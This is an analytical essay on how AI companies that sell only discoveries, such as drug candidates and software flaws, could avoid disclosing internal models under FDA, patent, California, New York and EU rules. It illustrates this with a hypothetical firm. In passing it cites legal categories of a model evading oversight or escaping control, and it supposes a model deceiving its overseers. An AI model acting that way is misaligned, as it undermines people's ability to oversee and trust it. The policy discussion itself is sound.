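Draft guidance issued in January 2025 by the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out seven steps for deciding whether to trust an AI model's output when a company uses it to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance would cover, for example, a model that predicts which trial participants need to stay in hospital for monitoring. It explicitly excludes drug discovery, so it would not cover a model that designed the drug. It also excludes the drafting of regulatory documents, so it would not apply to the way Enveda, one of Anthropic's partners, used Claude to draft such a document in four hours instead of the usual three months or so.

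In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten shared principles for using AI in drug development. The principles are broader, but they don't bind companies or require anyone to describe the model behind a candidate.

The FDA has a good reason for leaving drug discovery out of its guidance. A trial tests a molecule the same way whether it came from a chemist, a computer or an accident, and knowing the origin doesn't make patients safer. The FDA exists to judge medicines and would have to stretch that purpose to collect information about general AI models, so it is unlikely to do so in later versions of the guidance.

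Patent law gives companies a reason to say less about their AI's role in a discovery. In 2022 a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* that only a human can be an inventor. In February 2024 the US patent office issued guidance that required a significant human contribution to inventions made with AI. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025. The replacement treats AI as an instrument, like laboratory equipment, and requires a person to have conceived the invention, meaning that the person had a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention.

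A company that boasts that its model designed a molecule almost alone is therefore creating evidence that a rival could use to attack the patent. The risk grows with the model's share of the work, so companies with more capable models have more reason to stay silent, much as the strongest companies did in the earlier example. It is unclear how large the risk is. A chemist who chose among the model's designs, made one and recognised what it could do might well count as the inventor, but few courts have had to decide. Anthropic's eagerness to publicise Claude's part in its research suggests that the risk hasn't worried it much so far. A company whose income depended on the patents would probably be more careful.

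### Customers who may become competitors

Drugmakers buy access to AI models from companies that may compete with them. Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie all use Claude, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*. Novo also adopted Claude Science on 16 September, according to Jensen (2026) in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* quotes Genentech's head of research on bringing the models into its laboratory work.

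EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* describes Anthropic as a possible threat to these customers but considers firm conclusions premature. Anthropic's executives say they are focusing on neglected diseases. The two muscular dystrophy programmes fit that focus, which avoids direct competition for now. But a team that learns to develop drugs for rare diseases can use the same skills on common ones, and no public commitment binds Anthropic to avoid them. Ellis-Taitt reports that Edward Kliphuis, of the investment firm Sofinnova, expects a leading AI company to buy an entire drug company in 2027.

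Drugmakers that buy access can test a model on problems whose answers they already know from years of unpublished experiments. A customer afraid of its supplier would also have a reason to tell others about the model's faults. But it might keep quiet if it had no equally good alternative, and Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf shows that a customer can lose access because of rivalry.

In biology, the AI company also decides which customers get its best models, because knowledge that helps researchers could also help someone make a weapon. Since September, Anthropic has offered its strongest models with looser biological restrictions to research organisations that pass checks on their qualifications, security and ethics. These checks are sensible, but they give Anthropic some say over which tools its potential competitors can use.

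*Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026) shows that this kind of access can depend on personal contacts. Citrini Research, an investment newsletter, set aside $200,000 to test whether five people with little or no scientific training could design a drug with Claude. The public model blocked their first request. The newsletter's author telephoned contacts at AI companies until he reached someone at Anthropic, which sent a security questionnaire with more than 60 questions. Citrini couldn't meet the requirements, so in August the team worked at Anthropic's offices, using an internal model more advanced than any on sale. The model ran more than 300 helper agents overnight to design and score proteins, then sent its choices to a laboratory.

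The public learned from this that Anthropic had a stronger model for biology in August and roughly how much computing one project took. That is useful, and Citrini wrote about it freely. But Anthropic chose the guests, and it would be less likely to invite a drugmaker that planned to compete with it.

### The dispute over an enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had found an unusual DNA pattern in viruses. The pattern belonged to an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system did.

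Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team there had been sharing its unpublished research with Claude, and that Anthropic's discovery was "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people at the company had guided the search more than its announcement suggested.

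Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, covers both sides.

A coincidence is quite possible because the databases are public and several groups search them for systems of this kind. Two security firms similarly found the same flaw in PHP within a short time. But the finished discovery would look the same under at least three other explanations: the team's ideas got into Claude's training data, someone at Anthropic saw them, or the staff already suspected where to look and steered the agents there.

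Anthropic has the evidence that could distinguish between these explanations. The instructions given to the agents would show how much staff steered the search. Records of who opened users' transcripts, and of what went into the training data, would test the company's two denials. If the model was on sale, outsiders could give it the same databases and a neutral request, then count how often it found the system. If it succeeded often, human steering would look less necessary, but the result could not rule out that the model had learned of the system in training. It would be better to test a model trained before the Copenhagen team began its conversations.

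Anthropic's account may well be true, and no evidence has emerged to contradict it. But a drugmaker that enters an unpublished drug target into Claude relies on the same assurances, and must now judge them knowing that Anthropic has its own drug programmes.

Mestre could raise his objection only because Anthropic published the finding. If the company had kept the system as a trade secret and used it in its own laboratory, he would have had nothing to compare with his team's work. A patent application would have revealed it, but normally not for 18 months.

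## Evidence from industries that must disclose

Economists have asked research managers in many industries whether patents or secrecy protect an invention better, and other researchers have measured the effects of rules that force companies to disclose. Their findings suggest how strongly a company would resist reporting on a model it kept in-house, and what a reporting rule would need in order to work.

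### Why companies keep processes secret

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 research managers in 130 American manufacturing industries. The managers rated several ways of protecting a new product or production process from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). In 1994 Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh asked 1,478 American research laboratories for what percentage of innovations each method had worked, and published the answers in 2000.

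| Method | Processes, score out of 7 | Products, score out of 7 | Processes, % of innovations | Products, % of innovations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 | 23 | 35 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 | 51 | 51 |
| Lead time | 5.1 | 5.4 | 38 | 53 |
| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 | 31 | 43 |

In both surveys, patents were rated last of these four methods for processes. Secrecy was rated below patents for products in the earlier survey, but by 1994 it was rated well above them for both products and processes.

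According to Levin and colleagues, the difference arises because a company wants customers to notice and buy a new product, and rivals can buy it too and take it apart. A company can keep a process inside its factory, and some don't patent their processes because they want to hide "either the fact or the details of an innovation".

When a company sells access to an AI model, the model is a product that the company advertises and rivals can query. If the company keeps the model and sells only its discoveries, those become the products and the model becomes a process. The surveys therefore suggest that the company would guard its model much more closely than a seller of access does, and might hide the model's existence. It could still patent some of the discoveries. Of the 18 industries that gave Levin's team the most responses, drugs was the only one where most managers rated product patents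 above every other method of protection. Isomorphic, which develops molecules with a private design engine, fits this pattern.

In newer surveys, companies still rate secrecy above patents. *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) used US Census Bureau surveys from 2008 to 2015. Among information technology firms, 38 per cent rated trade secrets at least somewhat important, compared with 15 per cent for patents. The surveys had no questions about lead time, so they can't show whether secrecy matters more than being first. *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (National Science Board, 2026) confirms the preference for trade secrets over patents among American companies, including those that do research.

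The importance companies placed on trade secrets and patents in 2022 differed a lot by industry. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*, 65 per cent of drugmakers that did or funded research called trade secrets very important, and 59 per cent said so of patents. Among software publishers, the figures were 45 per cent for trade secrets and 16 per cent for patents. In finance and insurance, they were 80 and 6 per cent. A bank that finds a better way to price risk or predict a market makes money by using the method itself, so finance may be the closest match for an AI company that profits from using its own results.

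All these surveys asked how firms protect inventions from competitors. A company determined to keep a process from its rivals might not mind describing it to a regulator in confidence, if it trusted the regulator not to leak it.

### Clinical trials and the duty to post results

A company that tests a drug has a reason to publish good results and withhold bad ones. In 2007 Congress required the sponsors of many trials to post their results, good or bad, on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. The sponsor, which is the organisation that starts and controls the trial, must post them within one year of the last participant's final check for the trial's main outcome.

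The law did not make clear which trials it covered. In 2016 the government published a rule to settle this, and the first results under the rule were due in January 2018. A sponsor that misses the deadline can be fined up to a daily limit, which was originally $10,000 and had risen with inflation to $12,103 by 2019.

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked every trial on the registry on 16 September 2019. Of the 316,342 trials, 4,209 had results due. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 41 per cent of these and late for another 23 per cent, leaving 1,523 trials with no results. The share on time hadn't improved since July 2018.

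Large and experienced sponsors did much better than small ones. After adjusting for other differences between trials, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-commercial sponsors. If a university had a 40 per cent chance of reporting a trial on time, a company would have had about a 67 per cent chance. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31 per cent reported on time. Lack of staff and routine probably explains many of the missed deadlines. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, which looks more deliberate.

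The study doesn't show how much difference the rule made, because it has no comparison group of similar trials without a duty to report. An earlier study found that sponsors had reported only 13 per cent of trials on time, but it counted some trials that the law didn't cover. DeVito and colleagues also relied on what sponsors had entered in the registry, and some of the missing results may have appeared in journals.

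They estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but found no record of a single fine or any other enforcement of the rule. An FDA official told them that the agency's goal was voluntary compliance.

The FDA has since become somewhat stricter. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, who were responsible for over 3,000 trials according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that, by the agency's own count, 29.6 per cent of the studies that the law very probably covered had no results. That is lower than the 36 per cent of 2019, but the two figures may describe quite different sets of trials, because the FDA didn't say which period it had examined, as the law firm King & Spalding notes.

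After a reminder, the FDA's next steps are a public warning called a pre-notice, a formal notice of noncompliance and then a fine, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). It doesn't appear to have fined anyone yet, almost nine years after the first trial results were due.

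The FDA doesn't publicly track whether sponsors report trial results on time, so an outside group, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, does part of that job. Its public website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, tracks trials with overdue results and ranks their sponsors. The institute doesn't need anyone's permission, because the registry lists a trial whether or not its sponsor reports the results.

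### Patents and publication after 18 months

Until late 2000, the US patent office published an invention only when it granted the patent, which could take years, and it never published rejected applications. A 1999 law changed this for applications filed on or after 29 November 2000. The office now publishes them 18 months after the first filing, unless the applicant promises not to seek a patent abroad.

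In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu studied a law that brought forward the publication of most US patents by about two years. They compared US patents with their European "twins", patents on the same inventions. Europe already published after 18 months and wasn't affected by the law, so a change in the US patents that the twins didn't share was probably due to the law.

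After the change, later inventors cited US patents more often and sooner. Very similar patents became less common and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that companies wasted less effort duplicating each other's inventions. Listed companies in fields where patents had been slow to appear also spent more on research after the law, with a rise of 4 per cent for each standard deviation of extra delay before it.

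This is fairly good evidence that earlier publication didn't discourage research, as inventors' groups had feared it would. But the twins are an imperfect comparison because a determined rival could already read about the same invention in Europe, which would make the measured effect too small. The technology boom also ended at about the time the law took effect, which hurt some fields more than others. Patent data can't show how many inventions companies stopped patenting and kept secret instead.

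Patent applicants accept publication in return for legal protection, but a company that had to report on an unreleased model would get nothing comparable. Even in the patent system, the government can issue secrecy orders that block publication for reasons such as national security. About 6,500 patents were under these orders at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the National Science Board.

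### Deadlines for software flaws

Coordinated disclosure of software flaws is mostly a custom rather than a legal duty, but people who find flaws do publish them when a deadline passes. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, tested whether publication makes software companies release fixes faster. It compared how quickly companies released fixes before and after a flaw became public, using records from the security website SecurityFocus and from CERT, an American centre that passed reports of flaws to software companies and normally published them after 45 days.

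Software makers were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix on any given day once a flaw was public. If the daily chance rose from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent, for example, the time until half of all flaws had a fix would fall from 69 days to 27. Makers also fixed severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source makers were faster than others.

The true effect could be smaller than the study's estimate because the flaws published early were not a random sample. People may have published mainly the flaws that were easy to find or already under attack, which makers would have hurried to fix anyway. The data are also over twenty years old, and the study measures the effect of publication more directly than the effect of the threat of publication.

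Google's Project Zero has published newer figures on the threat of disclosure. It reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021, and makers fixed 93 per cent of them. In 2021 the average fix took 52 days, down from about 80 in 2018, and only one flaw remained unfixed after its deadline and a two-week extension. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the threat, because there is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. Project Zero also looks mostly at products from large companies with security staff. Volunteers who receive hundreds of AI-generated reports may be unable to work faster, and Anthropic has already let some of its own deadlines pass.

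### What a disclosure rule needs

Comparing the three rules suggests that an effective disclosure rule needs a clear trigger, information that outsiders can check, a delay that companies can tolerate and a sanction that someone enforces.

| | Trial results | Patent applications | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | One year after the last check of the main outcome | 18 months after first filing | A set number of days after the maker hears of the flaw |
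| Checkable fact | Whether the registry holds results | The contents of the application | Whether the flaw exists and the fix works |
| Tolerable delay | One year, or longer for some unapproved products | 18 months | Usually 90 days or less |
| Sanction in use | Letters, but apparently no fines | None needed, because the office publishes | Publication by the finder |
| Result | 41 per cent on time in 2019 | Publication is automatic | Faster fixes |

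The trial rule meets the first three conditions but falls short on the fourth. The other two rules hardly depend on the company's cooperation, because the patent office already has the application and the finder already knows the flaw. For trial results, the FDA has to make the sponsor act, and the sponsor loses nothing by ignoring a threat that the FDA never carries out.

Let *k* be the disclosure cost, *f* the daily fine, *t* the number of days for which the company would have to pay it and *p* the chance that the regulator imposes it. A company that cared only about money would disclose if

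*p* × *f* × *t* > *k*.

At $12,103 a day, withholding a result for a year would cost a company $4.4 million if the FDA always imposed the fine. If publishing a bad result would cost the company $20 million in sales, withholding it would be profitable for about four and a half years. With *p*, the probability of a fine, close to zero, it would be profitable indefinitely. Yet sponsors reported 64 per cent of trials without any enforcement, so respect for the law, fear for their reputation or routine must also influence them.

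### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The largest difference between clinical trials and AI models is that regulators know a trial exists. Hospitals, ethics committees, doctors and patients all take part in it. Sponsors also have a strong reason to register a trial before it begins, because leading medical journals have refused since 2005 to publish trials that weren't. A company can build and use an AI model involving only its own staff. Its cloud provider may see how much computing power it uses but not what for, and METR learned of Anthropic's internal snapshots only because Anthropic gave it access.

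If regulators don't know how many models exist, they can't measure compliance. DeVito and colleagues could work out that sponsors had reported 41 per cent of trials on time because they could count the ones that were missing. Suppose an AI company has five unreleased models and reports on two of them. A regulator who knows only about those two will conclude that the company has fully complied, when it has reported on only 40 per cent of them. Neither larger fines nor more willingness to impose them would help, since *p* is zero for a model the regulator has never heard of. A rule for AI would therefore need something like trial registration, which creates a record before there is any result to hide.

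A clear trigger for disclosure is also harder to find for a model than for a clinical trial. A trial's completion can be dated from its last participant, but a model has no obvious moment of completion because staff may start using an early snapshot while training continues. If a report were due on completion, a company could delay it by never declaring the model finished. The date when staff first used the model for real work would be harder to manipulate, though a regulator would need the company's records to confirm it.

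A report on a model would also be harder to check than a report on a clinical trial. Sponsors register a trial's main outcome in advance, so outsiders can at least see whether they reported it, but tests of a model's dangerous abilities have no agreed equivalent.

The delays that inventors and drug companies can accept would be far too long for AI. At the pace dprkay used for Anthropic's internal scores, a model would be more than 40 points behind the newest one after 18 months. That is over eight times the average gap between Anthropic's staff and the public in 2026. A public report that late would be useful to historians but would come too late to serve as a warning. A confidential report could come much sooner, because rivals wouldn't see it, but the public would then depend on the regulator to act on it.

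Fines designed for drug trials would also be too small. At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic takes in $12,103 about every six seconds.

AI regulation has one advantage over drug regulation, which is that only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, whereas the FDA has to watch thousands of sponsors, many of them small. These AI companies have lawyers and compliance staff, like the large drug companies that reported most reliably, and a regulator could check each of them individually.

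## What present laws require of a company that sells only results

A regulator can check a handful of AI companies individually only if the law requires them to report something. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have written rules for frontier AI companies, mostly with released models in mind. No leading company sells only discoveries yet, so this section uses a hypothetical one to show how much of those rules would still apply.

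Tarn is a hypothetical company with headquarters in San Francisco, an office in New York and a few staff in Dublin. It trained a general-purpose model using 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and nobody outside the company can use it. Staff give the model tasks and check its output. They sell information about software flaws to the software's makers and to governments, and they sell drug candidates to drugmakers. Last year Tarn took in $800 million. The rules for these products barely apply to the model, because the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty falls on a product's manufacturer and drug regulators assess the drug.

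### Why selling a result is not deployment

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad and adaptable model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places extra duties on a "large frontier developer" such as Tarn, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous calendar year.

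The public learns most from the transparency report that a company must publish by the time it deploys a model. The report gives the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

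Tarn's customers get a description of a flaw or the structure of a molecule. They can't use, modify or copy the model, so on a plain reading Tarn never deploys it and never owes a transparency report. The result would be the same in New York, where the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, has the same definition of deployment.

The line is less clear if Tarn automates its service. A client who uploads code to Tarn's website and gets a report straight from the model is arguably using the model, but one who emails the code to an engineer, who then runs the model, probably isn't. Tarn would therefore have a legal reason to keep the engineer, even though the client would hardly notice the difference. Tarn would also have to be careful about letting a drugmaker's scientists use the model at its offices, unless they came mainly to develop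 or evaluate the model, which both laws exempt.

### The duties that remain

Tarn must still publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how Tarn sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risk that a model in internal use evades oversight. Tarn must follow the framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. It may black out trade secrets if it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

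The public could infer from the framework that Tarn had trained a frontier model or started to, but Tarn wouldn't have to name the model or publish any test results. One of the ten subjects is the use of outside assessors. The law only requires Tarn to describe its approach and sets no minimum, so Tarn could apparently comply by explaining that it uses very few assessors.

The internal-use summary requirement applies more clearly to Tarn, because it doesn't depend on deployment. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, Tarn must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The office gets the summary but not the tests behind it. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders can't use that law to see what companies filed in the first year. From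 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but the report doesn't have to cover the summaries.

California also bars Tarn from punishing employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Tarn must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on what it has done about them. An employee who negotiates the sale of flaws would probably not be covered, although an older California law protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53. Neither law protects employees for going to a journalist.

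New York's law has no whistleblower rules, but it requires large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Tarn would have to give its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the office would publish most of this. Tarn wouldn't have to list its models. The office can make further rules, including new reporting requirements, without another vote in the legislature.

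| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Public register of developers | No | Yes, with renewal every two years |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule that the office accepts |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened |
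| Passing summaries to other agencies | No express power | Allowed |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Tarn takes in $800 million a year, or $1 million about every 11 hours. A single fine would therefore do little to persuade it to reveal a fact worth more to it as a secret, though a court case would also damage its reputation and take up its time.

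Both laws require a company's framework to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, object that neither law defines "extensive" by the length of use, its volume or how much the company relies on it. They are right, but the word qualifies only this part of the framework. The duty to send summaries covers internal use of any extent.

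Tarn could hardly deny that its use is extensive, since its whole income depends on it, but it could dispute when the use became extensive. Suppose its staff try a new model on 100 tasks in March and 10,000 in April, and make the first sale in June. Tarn could schedule its review for any of those months, and the later it chose, the longer the model would have been in use without one.

### Harms that the state laws leave out

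Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

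The first of these covers Tarn's drug work, because a model that can design medicines may also be able to design poisons. The sale of flaws fits these categories badly. If Tarn sold a flaw to a broker and the broker's customer used it to shut down hospitals, the damage could easily exceed $1 billion. But people would have planned and carried out the attack, so it probably wouldn't count as the model's own unsupervised conduct. Both laws also exclude risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, which might be Tarn's best customer. Tarn could therefore send California honest quarterly summaries that hardly mention its main business.

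Neither law treats theft of the model as a critical incident in its own right unless the theft results in death or injury. If thieves copied Tarn's model in May and used it to hurt someone in October, Tarn would not have to report the theft as such until October.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body, an exception that New York's text lacks. If an intelligence agency bought flaws from Tarn on condition that the company told nobody how it had found them, Tarn could argue that the contract overrode part of its duty to report under SB 53.

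The revenue threshold might matter most for a company that sells discoveries. Money from investors isn't revenue, and a drug candidate may earn little for a decade. Isomorphic Labs, for example, has raised far more from investors than Eli Lilly and Novartis paid it up front. A similar company that trained a frontier model and had no rich parent company would not have to produce a framework or internal-use summaries. It would still have to report incidents, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

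California has a way to fix this, because its Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update three definitions, which include "large frontier developer" but not "deploy."

### Federal opposition

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directs federal agencies to challenge laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is to look for laws that may unconstitutionally regulate trade between states or infringe free speech.

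An executive order can't repeal a state law. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York has gone ahead with its RAISE Act. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported in November that developers could now register, and that an Illinois law, SB 315, would also take effect in 2027. A week later, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Tarn would be unwise to count on the federal government to block state laws, though it might delay spending on compliance while the federal threat to them lasted.

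### The EU's broader test

The EU's AI Act could apply to Tarn more easily. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) examines how the Act might cover a model that never leaves the company and concludes that the question is still open. The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them.

The Act covers a system when a company places it on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". That seems to cover the system that Tarn's Dublin staff use. If Tarn closed the Dublin office, Article 2(1)(c) might still apply, because it covers companies outside the EU when people in the EU use their systems' output. A report on a flaw, sent to a German software maker, is fairly clearly output, and so is the design of a molecule. A vial of the compound that Tarn's chemists made from the design is less clearly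 output.

If the EU AI Act covered only the system, it would impose few duties. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and systems that find flaws or design drugs probably aren't in that group. Amendments that took effect in July also delayed many of these duties until 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

The duties for general-purpose models matter more. They begin when a company places a model on the EU market. Tarn would deny having done so, but Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to supplying others with a product or service, as long as nobody's rights are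 affected. Tarn doesn't qualify for this exemption, because it needs the model to produce everything it sells.

In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission reads the Act in much the same way, counting a model as placed on the market if it is used in internal processes essential to a product or service. Selling results therefore does not count as "deployment" in California, but in Europe it is the best evidence that the Act covers Tarn's model.

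Tarn's lawyers could still dispute this. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it, and the article on scope mentions putting systems into service but not putting models into service. If Tarn ran the model only in California and sent only results to Europe, it could also argue that nobody had made the model available in the EU. Article 2(1)(c), the provision on output, doesn't mention models.

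If the model duties do apply, they go well beyond the American ones. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Tarn's took thirty times that many. Tarn would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model would pass this threshold, which would create an early record, as registration does for a clinical trial. Tarn would also have to test the model, report serious incidents and publish a summary of its training data, from which the public would learn that the model existed.

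The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking these duties since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Tarn could be fined up to about $24 million.

Companies can show compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, including its use in developing other models. Kwon and Casper point out that this report is due when a company places the model on the market. For purely internal systems, they expect regulators to see mainly a high-level framework. But if Tarn's model counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, Tarn should owe the detailed report too.

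### Could a drug-discovery system claim the research exemption?

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if their maker developed them and put them into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Tarn might claim that its drug-design system qualifies.

Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither, so he turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research as work to develop a product or scale up its production. Pistillo's examples of purely scientific work include a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. He would not exempt a system that helps a company make better commercial AI.

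Drug discovery falls somewhere between these examples. Tarn's chemists work with tiny quantities in a laboratory, but Tarn means to sell what they find. Tarn could point out that the Act refers to product-oriented research on AI systems, not on medicines. EU data-protection law also counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. Pistillo himself doubts that scale is a reliable test, since some pure science, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous.

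The argument is reasonable for a system that only designs drugs. It is much weaker for the general model inside the system, because Tarn also uses that model to find flaws that it sells. Pistillo leaves open what happens when only the system or only the model qualifies. The exemption covers "AI systems or AI models", so the system might be exempt while the model stayed under the Act. A company that wanted the exemption would do better to train a separate model for drugs, and exempting that model would also be less worrying.

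Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model enters service. Tarn could rely on this exemption during training, but only briefly after its staff began producing results to sell.

### Three gaps, tested on Tarn

Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses in how these laws treat internal deployment: their scope is unclear, their assessments go out of date as the model changes, and regulators depend on the company for information.

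A seller of results could exploit the limited scope of New York's RAISE Act, which covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A company that sells New Yorkers access to its model makes the model available there. But if Tarn closed its New York office, it could go on selling flaws to Wall Street banks, and the act would probably no longer apply to it.

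Internal models can also change faster than the reports on them. Because Tarn has no customers who need a stable version, it can retrain its model every night, connect it to new tools and make separate copies for chemistry and security. At the recent pace of 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, the best models improve by about seven points between quarterly summaries. That is more than the average gap between Anthropic's staff and the public in 2026. The Code of Practice deals with this better, because it requires a company to update its report when the model's abilities change materially, for example through new tools. But the company decides what is material, and it might never judge 90 small changes to be material.

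The lack of independent information is harder to repair. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need to know about a model before they can demand information about it. Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model, and would forbid a developer that didn't comply to deploy a model. That penalty wouldn't threaten Tarn, which sells only results.

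The claim that internal deployment generates no outside signals is too strong, at least for a company like Tarn. Tarn's customers, patents and published flaws would suggest that it had a strong model, and a regulator could ask about it. But Tarn would choose whether to make most of those signals public, and none would reveal a second model that it used only for AI research.

### What investors would learn

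If Tarn sold shares to the American public, it would have to disclose much more. Its S-1 registration statement would describe the business, main risks, finances and important contracts. Investors would probably see how much revenue came from flaws and how much from drugs, and large commitments to buy computing power would give a rough idea of the scale of its models. US accounting rules would also require Tarn to disclose if a single customer supplied 10 per cent or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. After the listing, it would have to file regular reports and announce certain events within days.

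These documents are public, and investors can sue over false statements in them, so they are more reliable than a press release. But they needn't list unreleased models or report how often a model fails, unless investors need the information to judge the company. Tarn could also black out sensitive contract terms that weren't material, and it would have to leave out classified information.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, the US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that this depends on how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company. The public would care about the damage to everyone else as well. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster, *H* the damage it would do and *V* the value of the company's shares. The public's expected loss is *p* × *H*. Shareholders can't lose more than their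 shares are worth, so even if the company had to pay for all the damage, their expected loss would be

*p* × min(*H*, *V*).

Suppose Tarn is worth $10 billion and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $10 million, or 0.1 per cent of their investment. If Tarn also had a $400 million drug candidate with an even chance of failing, the expected loss from the drug would be $200 million, 20 times as much, although its failure would endanger nobody. Tarn would probably describe the drug in detail and mention the possible disaster in a general warning about risks.

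Securities law also lets companies keep quiet about many things, because the court held in *Basic* that silence isn't misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. An S-1 faces a stricter rule, and investors can sue if it leaves out a material fact that the law requires it to include. Courts have found that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. If Tarn's model had deceived its overseers in a way that investors would care about, Tarn could not safely write that future models "may" do so.

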